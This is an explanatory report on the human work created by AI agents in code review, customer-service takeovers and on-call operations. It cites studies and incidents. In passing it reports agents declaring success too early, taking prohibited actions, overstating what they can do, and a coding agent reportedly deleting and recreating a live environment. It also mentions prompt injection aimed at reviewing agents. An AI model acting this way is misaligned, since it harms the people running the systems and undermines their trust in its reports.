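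It is weak evidence about problems that are slower to appear or less obvious. A revert happens only when someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change, so reverts won't reveal a security hole that nobody has found, or code that works but is hard to modify. The check on follow-up fixes misses any repair that another developer makes, or that comes in the third week. The firm may also have used AI for safer changes. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share of reverts fell even though developers were undoing more changes than before.

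In the study, pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, compared with 2.1 times for new features. This gives some reason for concern, because developers may have been repairing new bugs that AI had introduced. They may instead have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the firm's list of reported problems.

### How people review agents' pull requests

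*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests to popular open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and people visibly took part in reviewing only 16%. Much of this reflects which projects agents contribute to, rather than neglect of agents' work. In projects with both agent and human authors, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of all agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of all human-written ones.

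In those reviews, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with less than 2% of their comments on human-written pull requests. Reviewers were therefore partly doing the same work as a developer who supervises her own agent.

Duma and colleagues counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't tell whether someone had read it. Under the same rule, the human review rate at the firm with the doubling target would be 21%, not 68%.

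Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in public projects. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones. Maintainers may have learned to be more careful with agents, whereas a firm that counts merged pull requests gives its staff a reason to be less careful. The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the code, while only one developer had seen the code in 21.5% of human-written ones. Agents' code is reviewed more than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as an author checking her own work.

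When people do discuss agents' code, the discussion is somewhat longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Conversations that a person started about agent-written code had 11.8% more comments than those about human-written code. The average for human-written code was only 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations. Some of the extra comments achieved little. In one exchange of 16 turns, an agent offered to submit part of its work as a separate pull request, then admitted that it could not create one. The reviewer asked it to disclose that limitation before making such offers.

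Reviewers may also want more from an agent's pull request than the code can supply. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human ones. They paid more attention to the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent, and they wanted credible tests and someone accountable for the result.

### The load on open-source maintainers

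Companies can hire more people or order their staff to review more code. But an open-source project depends on its maintainers, the experienced contributors who decide which code to accept, and most people who send them code don't work for them. An agent lets a stranger produce a contribution in minutes, but a maintainer still has to work out whether it is any good.

Some of this load predates today's agents. After projects adopted GitHub Copilot, each core contributor had about 10 more pull requests to review per year and made 164 fewer commits (saved changes to the code), according to *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025). The extra reviews alone are unlikely to account for the drop in commits. Contributions also needed more revision before maintainers could accept them, and core contributors had taken on maintenance in more repositories.

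Automated review can increase maintainers' workload, although Monperrus expects it to relieve them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) used GitHub's introduction of an AI reviewer in 2025 as a natural experiment. Human-written pull requests got through review faster, which made submitting code more attractive. Projects that adopted the AI reviewer received many more submissions, and maintainers' total workload rose. Over time people contributed less, but the increase in pull requests from bots persisted, and those took longer to review and merge.

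Other projects have tried to limit the AI-generated submissions they receive. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and understand the code they submit, and penalizes careless AI-generated work. The Linux kernel project has redirected duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports away from its private security list. These rules shift some of the checking back to contributors, although a maintainer still has to judge whether a contributor understands the code.

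### The case for ending human review

Monperrus draws a different conclusion from the same bottleneck and proposes that an independent agent review the writing agent's code. People would step in when the reviewing agent is uncertain or a change crosses a set risk threshold. They would still make decisions about new architecture and about regulated code for which a named person is legally liable.

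He argues that agents can now serve every goal of review more cheaply than people. They can look for defects in every change at any hour, enforce conventions, and write explanations and documentation that spread knowledge. He also argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end, because people can't keep up with the volume, and a reviewer who skims plausible code and sees the tests pass provides little assurance. So as agents catch more defects, human review adds less for the same cost.

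His argument about volume is the stronger one. The research he cited for his claim that human review becomes a rubber stamp predates coding agents, but the records from the firm with the doubling target fit the claim well. Reviewers there handled nearly all of the additional load by approving changes without comment.

The evidence that agents can replace these reviewers is more indirect. The paper contains no new experiment and relies heavily on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported problems in open-source projects. The best scores rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, but fixing a known problem is a different task from noticing one that nobody has reported.

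Yang, He and colleagues (2026) later tested that ability directly in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They gave agents 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had since confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before merging and missed the other half. The best agent identified the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. Each of the best agent's reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

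This agent caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but missed about a fifth of those they had caught. Together, people and the agent would have found 82.1% of all the bugs in the test, about ten points more than the agent alone. Reviewers had caught half of these bugs, but the researchers chose that mix, so the test does not show that human reviewers catch half of all defects. It also leaves out any bug that neither reviewers nor users found.

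Agents did considerably worse on 800 further tasks from a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the project. People were also better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. Yang and colleagues concluded that teams can skip human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. Given how much agents improved in five months, the range of such changes is likely to grow.

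### Shared blind spots

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewing agent from the same model family as the writing agent is likely to miss the same errors, because the two share much of their training. Without an external specification of what the code should do, the reviewing agent can only check the code against itself. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both said it worked.

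Monperrus anticipated this objection and proposes using several reviewers built on different models, along with agents trained to report uncertainty. The evidence for using different models is mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a competitor's found 56.7%. But two reviews by the competitor's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer.

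Yang and colleagues' results give even less support to mixing models. One of their agents, working alone, found about 57% of the bugs. Pooling three reviews raised this to about 61% with the same model and about 60% with three different models, and both approaches cost more than three times as much.

The other half of the reply, that agents will know which changes to pass to a person, matters more because the whole proposal depends on it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked agents whether finished code was correct, and the agents were right 53% of the time, little better than chance. This is consistent with the 71.9%, because an agent that makes five comments can include the real bug among them and still be unable to say whether a given change is safe to merge. Agents might do better if they could answer "unsure", which this test did not allow. But a team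 that used such verdicts to choose which changes people review would miss many of the ones that needed a person.

Uncaught errors also make later work worse. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. On average, agents completed 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when they learned from an outside test that a request had failed and had one chance to repair it.

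That outside check was a set of tests, not a human reviewer, so the result supports better verification more than it supports human review. But the tests have to come from something other than the agent's own reading of the code. People would then spend less time reading code and more time specifying what it must do, as Monperrus also expects.

Using agents as reviewers also creates a new security problem. An attacker can hide instructions in a pull request that tell the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defense.

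### Lost understanding

Even a reviewer that caught every bug would not ensure that anyone understands the code. Agarwal and colleagues use "comprehension debt" to mean the gap in understanding that builds up as people merge code they haven't understood. Developers in their sample described a cycle in which shallow review leaves them understanding the system less well, which makes their next review shallower. Junior developers would lose most, because they learn from detailed comments on their own code and from reading other people's.

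Agents' review comments don't currently make up for this. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of agents' comments concerned defects or code improvements, while human reviewers also asked about the purpose of a change and pointed colleagues to relevant parts of the project. Code authors adopted 56.5% of the specific edits that people suggested and 16.6% of those that agents suggested. The study covers reviews up to November 2025, so newer agents may do better.

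Monperrus replies that agents can explain any change on demand, in more detail than a busy senior engineer would. He grants that informal conversation might decline and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace it. He thinks teams should protect a system's overall design through design documents and separate architecture reviews, because line-by-line review never did so reliably. This seems right about design but is less convincing about understanding, since an explanation helps only if somebody takes the time to read it, and pair programming and mentoring also take people's time.

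The proposal could still save a lot of time. If agents flagged one in ten of the 310 pull requests in the table, people would review 31, compared with 89 before the mandate. They would spend less time on review unless each flagged change took nearly three times as long as a review did before. Each would probably take longer if Bainbridge is right, because the flagged changes would be the difficult ones and reviewers would no longer know the surrounding code.

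## Taking over failed customer service conversations

When a customer service agent fails, a person has to take over the conversation, work out what has happened and finish it while the customer waits. The most detailed evidence on these takeovers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed a randomized experiment there with 647 workers and 680,676 chats.

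### From the first message to the human finish

Before an agent replies, software sorts the incoming cases. Taobao's system lets the agent handle standardized problems and sends the rest to a person. Some agents only sort cases. The British bank NatWest built one that asks customers about a suspicious payment and classifies the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, to route it to the right team. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 3,000 simulated cases, and the best version improved accuracy by 30.6% over the bank's phone menu.

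The agent then tries to solve the problem. In an example chat from Taobao, a customer had paid 653 for an order and received a refund of only 598. The agent apologized, obtained a screenshot of the refund, and gave a scripted answer that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. Taobao's agent and human workers follow the same standard procedures, so the agent is most likely to fail when a case doesn't fit the script.

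Escalation, the passing of a case to a person, can start in several ways. Taobao runs two monitoring programs alongside the agent. One checks whether the request has moved beyond what the agent can handle, and the other looks for frustration or doubt in the customer's words. The worker who supervises the chat can also take over without waiting for an alert. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent at Nubank, a digital bank, hands over when a request falls outside its written routines, when it can't retrieve the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its answer. NatWest's system also looks for signs that a customer is vulnerable. In tests, over 90% of its handovers were correct, and it handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed a person.

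The person who takes over needs to know what has already happened. Gupta and colleagues want the worker to receive the full conversation, because customers judge the whole experience, not only the automated part. The worker still has to read it. In the refund chat, the worker promised to look into the matter, confirmed the order number, found a service fee that the customer's refund request had left out, and refunded the rest. This took six of the chat's nine exchanges, including two for thanks and good wishes.

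### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba assigned 302 of the 647 workers to supervise the agent, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The supervisors also kept handling the chats that the agent wasn't allowed to take, and typically had about three chats open at once. The agent ran for 17 days in August 2024, after a two-week baseline period. Wang and colleagues compared how much each group's results changed from that baseline.

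Taobao's workers are remote gig workers paid per chat. On chats that only people could handle, their pay also included a quality bonus. On chats that the agent was allowed to handle, the company paid by volume, whether the agent or the worker finished them. Workers were therefore paid for supervision, unlike much of the work around agents, but they earned no more for taking over a difficult chat than for one they never had to step into.

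Across all chats, average duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in customer ratings or repeat contacts. (A repeat contact is when a customer comes back about the same issue within seven days, which happened after 43% of chats.) The chats the agent was allowed to handle became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts on these chats rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. When the researchers analyzed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so a small increase seems more likely than none.

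These durations run from the start of a chat to its end. They include time when the worker was busy with another customer, so a 3% reduction in duration is not a 3% reduction in working hours.

The agent dates from May 2024, and the chats it could handle made up less than 10% of Taobao's volume, so its failure rate is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The experiment is better evidence of what happens once a person takes over, because that depends less on how good the agent is.

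### Three kinds of escalation

Workers took over 65% of the agent's chats. The software escalated a chat when it detected a request the agent could not handle (a technical escalation) or a customer who was frustrated or doubted the service (an emotional escalation). Workers also started some escalations, often because they noticed early signs of annoyance or expected a problem.

Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with chats that a person had handled from the beginning. The matched chats had similar customers, workers, issues and opening messages. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches.

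| Type of chat | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Started by the worker | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

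The paper's text reports somewhat different changes in duration, such as a 64.6% reduction for chats with no escalation, because it treats changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages. A change of −0.646 in the logarithm is a reduction of about 48% (e^−0.646 ≈ 0.52).

The agent saved time only on the chats it finished alone. After a technical escalation, people made up for the agent's limitations, but the customer's chat took longer, partly because of the time spent on the agent's failed attempt. Workers still needed about 5.5 rounds after taking over, compared with an average of 7.2 for a whole chat in the experiment, so the attempt probably didn't save them much work.

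Conversations escalated for emotional reasons recovered least and were taken over latest. The paper's averages imply that customers had gone through roughly seven rounds with the agent before an emotional takeover, compared with about three before a technical one and between three and four before one that the worker started. A frustration alert cannot go off until the customer sounds frustrated, but a worker who sees the agent misunderstand a request twice can step in sooner. These earlier, worker-started takeovers did less damage to ratings and may even have reduced repeat contacts.

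The comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because it matches chats only on how they began. The emotional group contains only chats that went badly, while the chats it is compared with include many that went well. Some of the gap would appear even if the agent had caused none of the anger. The experiment also didn't randomize the timing of takeovers, so it can't separate the effect of a late takeover from the effect of an angry customer.

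Low ratings after an emotional takeover may partly reflect what customers thought of the AI agent rather than the worker. Customers marked down chats that never escalated almost as much, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated. The longer chats and extra repeat contacts are better evidence that emotional takeovers went badly.

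Earlier alerts might help if software can reliably recognize annoyance. In Atreya and colleagues' tests, an automated rater running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, agreed with human raters only about 60% of the time on subjective qualities such as empathy and frustration. Wang and colleagues used a newer model to score customers' sentiment in the Taobao chats, and it agreed with human raters 87% of the time. Alibaba could probably build a better alert system now than it had in 2024.

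### How hard workers tried

Wang and colleagues also asked whether workers put less effort into emotional takeovers. They used the chat logs to measure how quickly workers replied and how many messages they sent after taking over. A language model scored those messages for empathy, solution quality, initiative, and how actively the worker sought information. Two research assistants scored 500 of the chats and agreed with the model at least 92% of the time on each measure.

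Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation and 10.0 after a technical one. The model rated them as proactive in 44% of emotional takeovers and 57% of technical ones. Their solutions scored 1.71 on a three-point scale in emotional takeovers and 1.86 in technical ones, while empathy was about the same in both. Workers accounted for 43% of the rounds in emotionally escalated chats, compared with 65% in technical ones, but this is poor evidence of low effort because the gap is largely due to their joining emotional chats later.

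The researchers attribute the drop to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will matter. That is plausible, though the researchers did not ask workers what they believed. The drop may also occur because workers who join late have fewer questions left to ask. Pay is a less likely explanation, because workers put more effort into technical takeovers than emotional ones, even though both paid the same.

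*How employees respond to customer anger and sadness* found that employees volunteered more help to sad customers than to angry ones, because they read sadness as a request for support and anger as blame. A customer who has spent seven rounds with a failing AI agent is more likely to sound angry than sad, and the worker who takes over then gets blamed for the agent's failure.

Failed conversations also seem to be difficult to recover when AI only assists a human representative. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment with 138 representatives and more than 250,000 conversations. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, replies were faster and customers happier in some chats, but the AI performed poorly when the company had already failed the customer once.

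### Chats the agent never touched

The experiment's most encouraging result is that workers who supervised the agent did better on chats it was not allowed to handle. They finished these chats 1.8% faster than the comparison group, and their ratings were 0.09 points higher. The effects are small, but these chats made up 94% of the total, so they probably account for more than half of the overall reduction in duration.

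The gain seems to come from workers having more attention for their other customers. Supervised chats took up some of a worker's open slots but needed less typing, and the number of simultaneous chats stayed the same. Workers switched away from their other customers slightly less often and spent six seconds less away from each one. They had a reason to give these customers their spare attention, because the quality bonus applied to those chats. A company that then gave each worker more chats at once could easily lose the benefit.

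The deployment eliminated some human work, and customers who never dealt with the agent benefited from this. Judging the deployment only by the chats the agent handled badly would be misleading.

### Newer agents and larger shares

Evidence on newer agents is less complete. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues tested five agents on live customers, comparing them with earlier versions or the existing service. The most successful agent helped customers whose bank cards had not arrived, and its team tried models including GPT-5. The share of customers served without a person rose by 29 percentage points, and satisfaction with the agent rose by 37 points on a scale based on whether customers would recommend the service.

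The comparison version was weak because it could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could look up deliveries and order a replacement card, so employees no longer had to take over and order the card themselves in the most common type of case. Giving an agent the authority to finish a task can therefore end some human work that better conversation alone would not.

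Other agents prevented fewer handovers. Nubank's debt agent, which helps customers agree on a repayment plan, raised satisfaction by 40 points but self-service by only 2.9 points. Its satisfaction score was 23.6 points below that of human experts, while the other four agents scored within about ten points of them. These gaps are hard to interpret because people receive the cases the agents can't handle, which may lower the human scores.

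*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes another deployed system, in which a language model makes decisions within a fixed workflow and cannot bypass the rules for handing conversations over to people. Reviewers judged 89.5% of its sessions accurate, compared with 79% for the system it replaced. The error rate fell by half, to about one in ten sessions.

Airbnb's AI handles a much larger share of cases than Taobao's did in 2024. Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) cites analysts who estimate the share at about 40% of all customer support issues in the latest quarter, up from 33% the quarter before. None of these three companies' reports measures how long people spend on the remaining cases, so the 2024 experiment is still the best evidence of how the workers are affected.

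### What a resolution rate counts

Companies usually describe an agent's success with a resolution rate, the share of cases it solves, or a containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a human employee joining. The two are easy to confuse because software can record whether an employee joined the chat much more easily than whether the customer's problem was solved.

Suppose 100 customers contact a company's AI agent. It solves the problem for 55 of them, and another 20 ask for a person and get one. The remaining 25 close the chat without a solution. Of these, 15 phone the company the next day and 10 give up. The containment rate is 80%, because 80 chats ended without a person. But the agent solved only 55 of the 100 problems, and people had to deal with another 35, including the 15 that arrived by phone, which the phone system counted as new cases.

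A wrong answer can raise the rate too. If a customer believes an incorrect statement about a refund and leaves satisfied, the chat looks like a success. Somebody may have to correct the mistake weeks later, when the money doesn't arrive.

Repeat contacts reveal some of these failures. In the Taobao experiment, 35% of the agent's chats ended without escalation, which a company could report as its containment rate. If customers came back after those chats at the overall rate of 43%, only about 20% of the agent's chats ended without either escalation or a second contact. Many customers also return after talking to a person, so these figures don't measure how much worse the agent was. Repeat contacts also don't identify customers who gave up for good.

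The rate also depends on which cases are counted. Fortune (2026) reported that Airbnb's chief executive told investors in August that the company's AI tool had resolved 45% of inquiries without a person. The analysts' figure for what appears to be the same quarter was 33%. Most likely, the 33% is a share of all support issues, and the 45% is a share of only those that went through the tool.

Companies can also raise the self-service rate by making it harder to reach a person. An interview from McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business describes companies doing this and says that callers arrive angrier as a result. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that transferring difficult cases and frustrated customers to people lowers the rate, though it usually raises satisfaction.

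### Why the remaining cases are harder

The cases left to people become harder on average even if no individual case has changed. Suppose a company gets 100 cases a day. Sixty are simple and take four minutes each, and forty are hard and take 14 minutes each. Together they take 800 minutes, an average of eight minutes per case.

An agent now resolves 50 of the simple cases. People handle the other 10 simple cases and the 40 hard ones, which take 600 minutes in total. The average is 12 minutes per case, up from 8. Because its cases were shorter, the agent took over half of the cases but only a quarter of the working time.

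The same selection means that workers meet angry customers more often. If 10% of simple cases and 30% of hard ones involve an angry customer, the share of angry customers among the cases that people handle rises from 18% to 26%. Workers get fewer pleasant calls between the angry ones, even though customers are no angrier than before.

This can lead managers to cut too many jobs. If the company in the example halves its staff because the agent resolves half of the cases, the remaining employees have 400 minutes for 600 minutes of work. If it also keeps its old target of eight minutes per case, good employees will look slow.

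The prediction fits what people in the industry report. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) cites leaders of outsourcing companies who say their staff now get harder problems that take longer. But this would happen even if AI agents only resolved the easy cases and left the hard ones to staff, so it doesn't show that agents make individual cases worse. The Taobao comparison is better evidence of that because it matches chats that started out alike.

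Airbnb's AI resolves 40% of issues, but support cost per booking fell by only 17% over the year, according to Morningstar's report. Selection might also help explain this gap. If the AI takes the cheapest cases, costs should fall by a smaller percentage than the number of cases left for people. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because the AI may already have been resolving some cases a year earlier, and it costs money to run.

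### Emotional labor after the handover

Customer service workers have to control their own feelings and respond to the customer's, which researchers call emotional labor. The Taobao experiment measured how workers treated angry customers but not how the work affected the workers. Evidence on stress comes mainly from surveys and interviews, which are weaker because they have no comparison group.

*S. Korea: Study finds AI introduction has worsened conditions* (Jae Lee, 2026) reports that 63.1% of call center workers in one South Korean survey had dealt with complaints about their employer's AI systems. The article's headline quotes a complaint that staff now spend an extra hour after their shifts processing calls. A 2026 Korea Times article, *When AI fails, women in Korea are left to pick up the pieces*, cites a survey by a union federation's research institute in which 60.8% said their conditions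 had worsened after the arrival of digital technologies, a category that includes AI but is much broader than AI agents.

One bank representative told the newspaper that customers now express irritation about three times as often as before. Some are already shouting when they reach her, after a long struggle with automated menus. Customers are also reluctant to hang up because they fear they won't reach a person again, which would make calls longer regardless of how difficult the problem is.

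The DeGroote interview describes many call center workers on medication and more of them taking stress leave. It attributes this to angrier callers and more complex calls, but the job was stressful long before AI agents. Ameenah Salaam's statement for the Communications Workers of America, a union, describes a long history of call centers surveilling workers and taking away their discretion. AI agents probably add to the strain, but the available evidence doesn't show how much.

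Customers' own agents have also started to create work. The Korean representative began receiving calls from AI assistants in November 2026, and they rose from about one a week to two or three a day within two weeks. Some transactions require the bank to verify the actual customer. One assistant insisted that it could complete the verification itself, and after a long explanation asked the bank to phone its user, who was busy. The customer saved time by delegating the errand, but the representative took on some of the work, making the call while other customers waited.

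Companies have to decide who should take over failed chats. A dedicated team might notice trouble earlier, but its members would face frustrated customers all day. In the Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, a researcher on the Taobao study, asked who would want that job and suggested extra training, incentives and recognition for those who do it. Taobao instead had the same people supervise the agent and handle ordinary chats. This keeps their skills in practice and benefits their other customers, but they may step in too late when they are busy with other chats.

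If Bainbridge is right, a dedicated team would probably also get worse at the job over time, because its members would no longer handle cases from start to finish. The Taobao experiment lasted seventeen days, which was too short to test this. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, so no comparison group remained.

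## Standing by in live operations

Taobao's workers handled other chats between takeovers. Filling the time between problems is harder in live operations, such as keeping a website running or a fleet of driverless cars moving, because failures may come hours apart and need immediate attention. Companies therefore pay people to be available. An on-call engineer keeps a phone within reach through nights and weekends and has to start work when it goes off.

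*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a team of eight engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, who took turns being on call for a week at a time. The team received 232 tickets in 17 weeks, or about 14 a week. If an agent had resolved half of them alone, the engineer on call would have had about seven tickets a week, but the team would have needed just as many weeks of cover. Standby time falls only if one person can cover more systems, which depends on how specialized the remaining problems are.

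### One incident from alert to closure

Meta uses an agent called Diviner to investigate outages. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a type of incident that recurs there. A system that runs AI models suddenly rejects requests, and its processes keep crashing. The cause may be a fault in another service, a traffic test, a software update, a changed setting or a badly formed request, and each needs a different fix. The table follows such an incident from start to finish.

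| Stage | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Starts investigating, sometimes before the problem is serious enough to open an incident | Nothing yet |
| Scope | Works out which services, regions and times the fault affects | The on-call engineer responds and establishes the same facts |
| Diagnosis | Tests several possible causes at once and links each finding to evidence | Experts on other services join, check the findings and follow up other causes |
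| Mitigation | Advises | An engineer decides what to do, such as undoing a change, and sees whether service recovers |
| Review | Supplies a record of its investigation, which another AI model scores | Responders confirm what the cause was |
| Update | Proposes changes to its own diagnostic instructions, which software tests on past incidents | The owner of the instructions approves, revises or rejects them |

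Diagnosis involves a lot of judgment. Suppose an update went out two minutes before the crashes began. The engineer reverses it, and the crashes continue. The update is now a less likely cause, but the engineer can't rule it out, because there may be two faults at once. If a search of the logs finds no errors, someone has to check that it covered the right machines and the right hour. An agent can easily mistake a search that timed out for one that found no errors.

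Diviner has no authority to change anything, but other companies let their agents do more. AWS describes the incident process at Property Finder, one of its customers, as "end-to-end autonomous". The process takes 14 minutes, whereas detection alone used to take two to three days. It is autonomous only in the mildest sense, that it acts without approval at each step. It still alerts the on-call engineer and ends with a pull request containing the fix, which a person would normally review.

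### How often agents find the cause

Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of the Meta incidents that had a reliable record to compare with, and a useful direction in 60%. The remaining 40% includes both unhelpful results and misleading ones, which are worse because they send people to the wrong place. Diviner found the exact cause of 55% of infrastructure and network faults but only 25% of those caused by product experiments. Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of that gap to missing data, such as a history of which experiment was running when, so it may close without a better model.

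Incidents in which teams used Diviner ended about 52% sooner but took only about 15% less engineering effort up to that point, probably because much of an outage is waiting. If an engineer spends an hour waiting for an expert on another service to join, an agent that finds the fault in 15 minutes shortens the outage by most of an hour but saves far less labor. The comparison is observational, and the teams that used Diviner may have had easier incidents or more staff.

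The saving also depended on work people had done beforehand. The 52% reduction comes from groups whose own experts had written diagnostic instructions for the agent, while groups without such instructions saw a reduction of 0 to 10%. The 15% saving covers effort before the outage ends, so it excludes the hours these experts spent writing instructions and the time owners spend approving changes to them. Diviner has been through more than 100 rounds of such updates and proposed about 30 new sets of instructions.

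AWS's figures show a similar gap between diagnosing a fault and fixing it. AWS reports that its agent cut investigation time by 58% but total time to resolution by 33% across nine teams at Amazon's advertising business in April and May 2026. After the investigation, people still have to choose a remedy and make sure it works.

Some vendors say their agents resolve incidents without human help. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that its operations agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across 3,000 of the company's internal services, "with up to 50% resolved autonomously". "Up to" could refer to the best service rather than the average, and the announcement promotes a free trial. Even if the average were 50%, people would have had to handle more than 750,000 incidents. In an earlier post, Microsoft counted 35,000 incidents that the agent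 had handled alone in nine months and 50,000 developer hours saved. If all of the savings came from those incidents, the agent saved about 1.4 hours on each. That is plausible, but the post doesn't subtract the time engineers spent setting up the agent and checking its findings.

Independent tests suggest that repair is harder for agents than diagnosis. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) gave agents a stream of overlapping faults and noisy alerts, as a real system would. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located the fault but rarely fixed it in time as the load increased. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of 20 repair tasks written by people, the best model reached 65%. Common failures were making repairs that didn't last, declaring success too early and taking prohibited actions. Newer models will probably score higher, but each of these failures creates work for whoever is on call.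 If an agent closes an incident too early, the engineer may get the alert an hour later and have less time to fix a system that the agent has already altered.

### Keeping runbooks up to date

On-call engineers and agents both rely on runbooks, documents that list the steps for diagnosing and fixing known problems. In D'Antonio and Xie's study, the agent read the team's runbook when a ticket arrived and posted a first assessment, typically within 36 seconds. The engineers remained responsible for the decisions.

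This speed had no clear effect on how long tickets stayed open. Based on the study's weekly figures, tickets raised by automatic alarms stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first eight weeks and 4.7 days in the next nine. There are no figures from before the agent was deployed, and a few difficult weeks can shift the average a great deal. The engineers said the agent helped them resolve problems faster. D'Antonio and Xie regretted that the ticketing system couldn't record time to diagnosis, which is more likely to show a benefit. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025.

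In the second phase, when a ticket closed, the agent also compared its first assessment with what had actually fixed the problem and suggested an addition to the runbook. An engineer then had to judge the suggestion and make the edit. Engineers made fewer edits than they received tickets, since the team expected them to update documentation but gave it a low priority. The runbook had already grown by 23%, to about 75,000 words, in the first eight weeks, before these suggestions began. Somebody has to keep all of that text correct, and an outdated document later contributed to an outage at Amazon's online store.

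### Agents that run office processes

Agents that handle email, scheduling or security alerts also need someone on standby, usually the person who owns the process. That person rarely has a rota or a colleague to hand over to. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) interviewed early users of agents that run around the clock, who described checking logs, reviewing output and stepping in before something went wrong. One investor wrote about a friend who left a party early to get back to his agents.

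Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes "chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If every step succeeds or fails independently and nobody corrects mistakes, only 36% of such workflows finish without an error (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Agents can notice and fix some of their own errors, so this estimate is pessimistic. Even so, an owner can't use an agent's accuracy on a single step to judge how much standing by the whole process needs.

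Companies can reduce how much people have to watch agents by deciding in advance which cases come back to a person. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, described a security system in which agents investigate each warning and pass on only the ones that seem to need a person. Analysts no longer read thousands of warnings, but a wrong decision either blocks legitimate customers or lets an attacker in. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant, had a client who wanted to fully automate messages to investors. The agent wrote good drafts but couldn't tell when an investor was losing interest, so a person still decided whether to send each one. These accounts date from February 2026 and come from people who build or sell such systems, so they are better evidence of what the work is like than of how much of it remains now.

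### The Amazon outages

Press reports have linked several outages at Amazon to AI tools, though Amazon disputes much of the reporting. The earliest happened in December 2025. The Decoder summarizes a Financial Times report in which four people said a customer-facing AWS system went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. The agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described a second outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools.

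Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected a single service, which customers use to track their AWS costs, in one of 39 regions. It also said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

The two accounts of the Kiro outage are compatible. An agent can delete a live system only if somebody has given it access, and overly broad access does no harm until a person or program uses it. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but when an agent acts without asking, there is one fewer chance for someone to hesitate. One of Amazon's remedies restores that chance by requiring a colleague's review for engineers' access to live systems.

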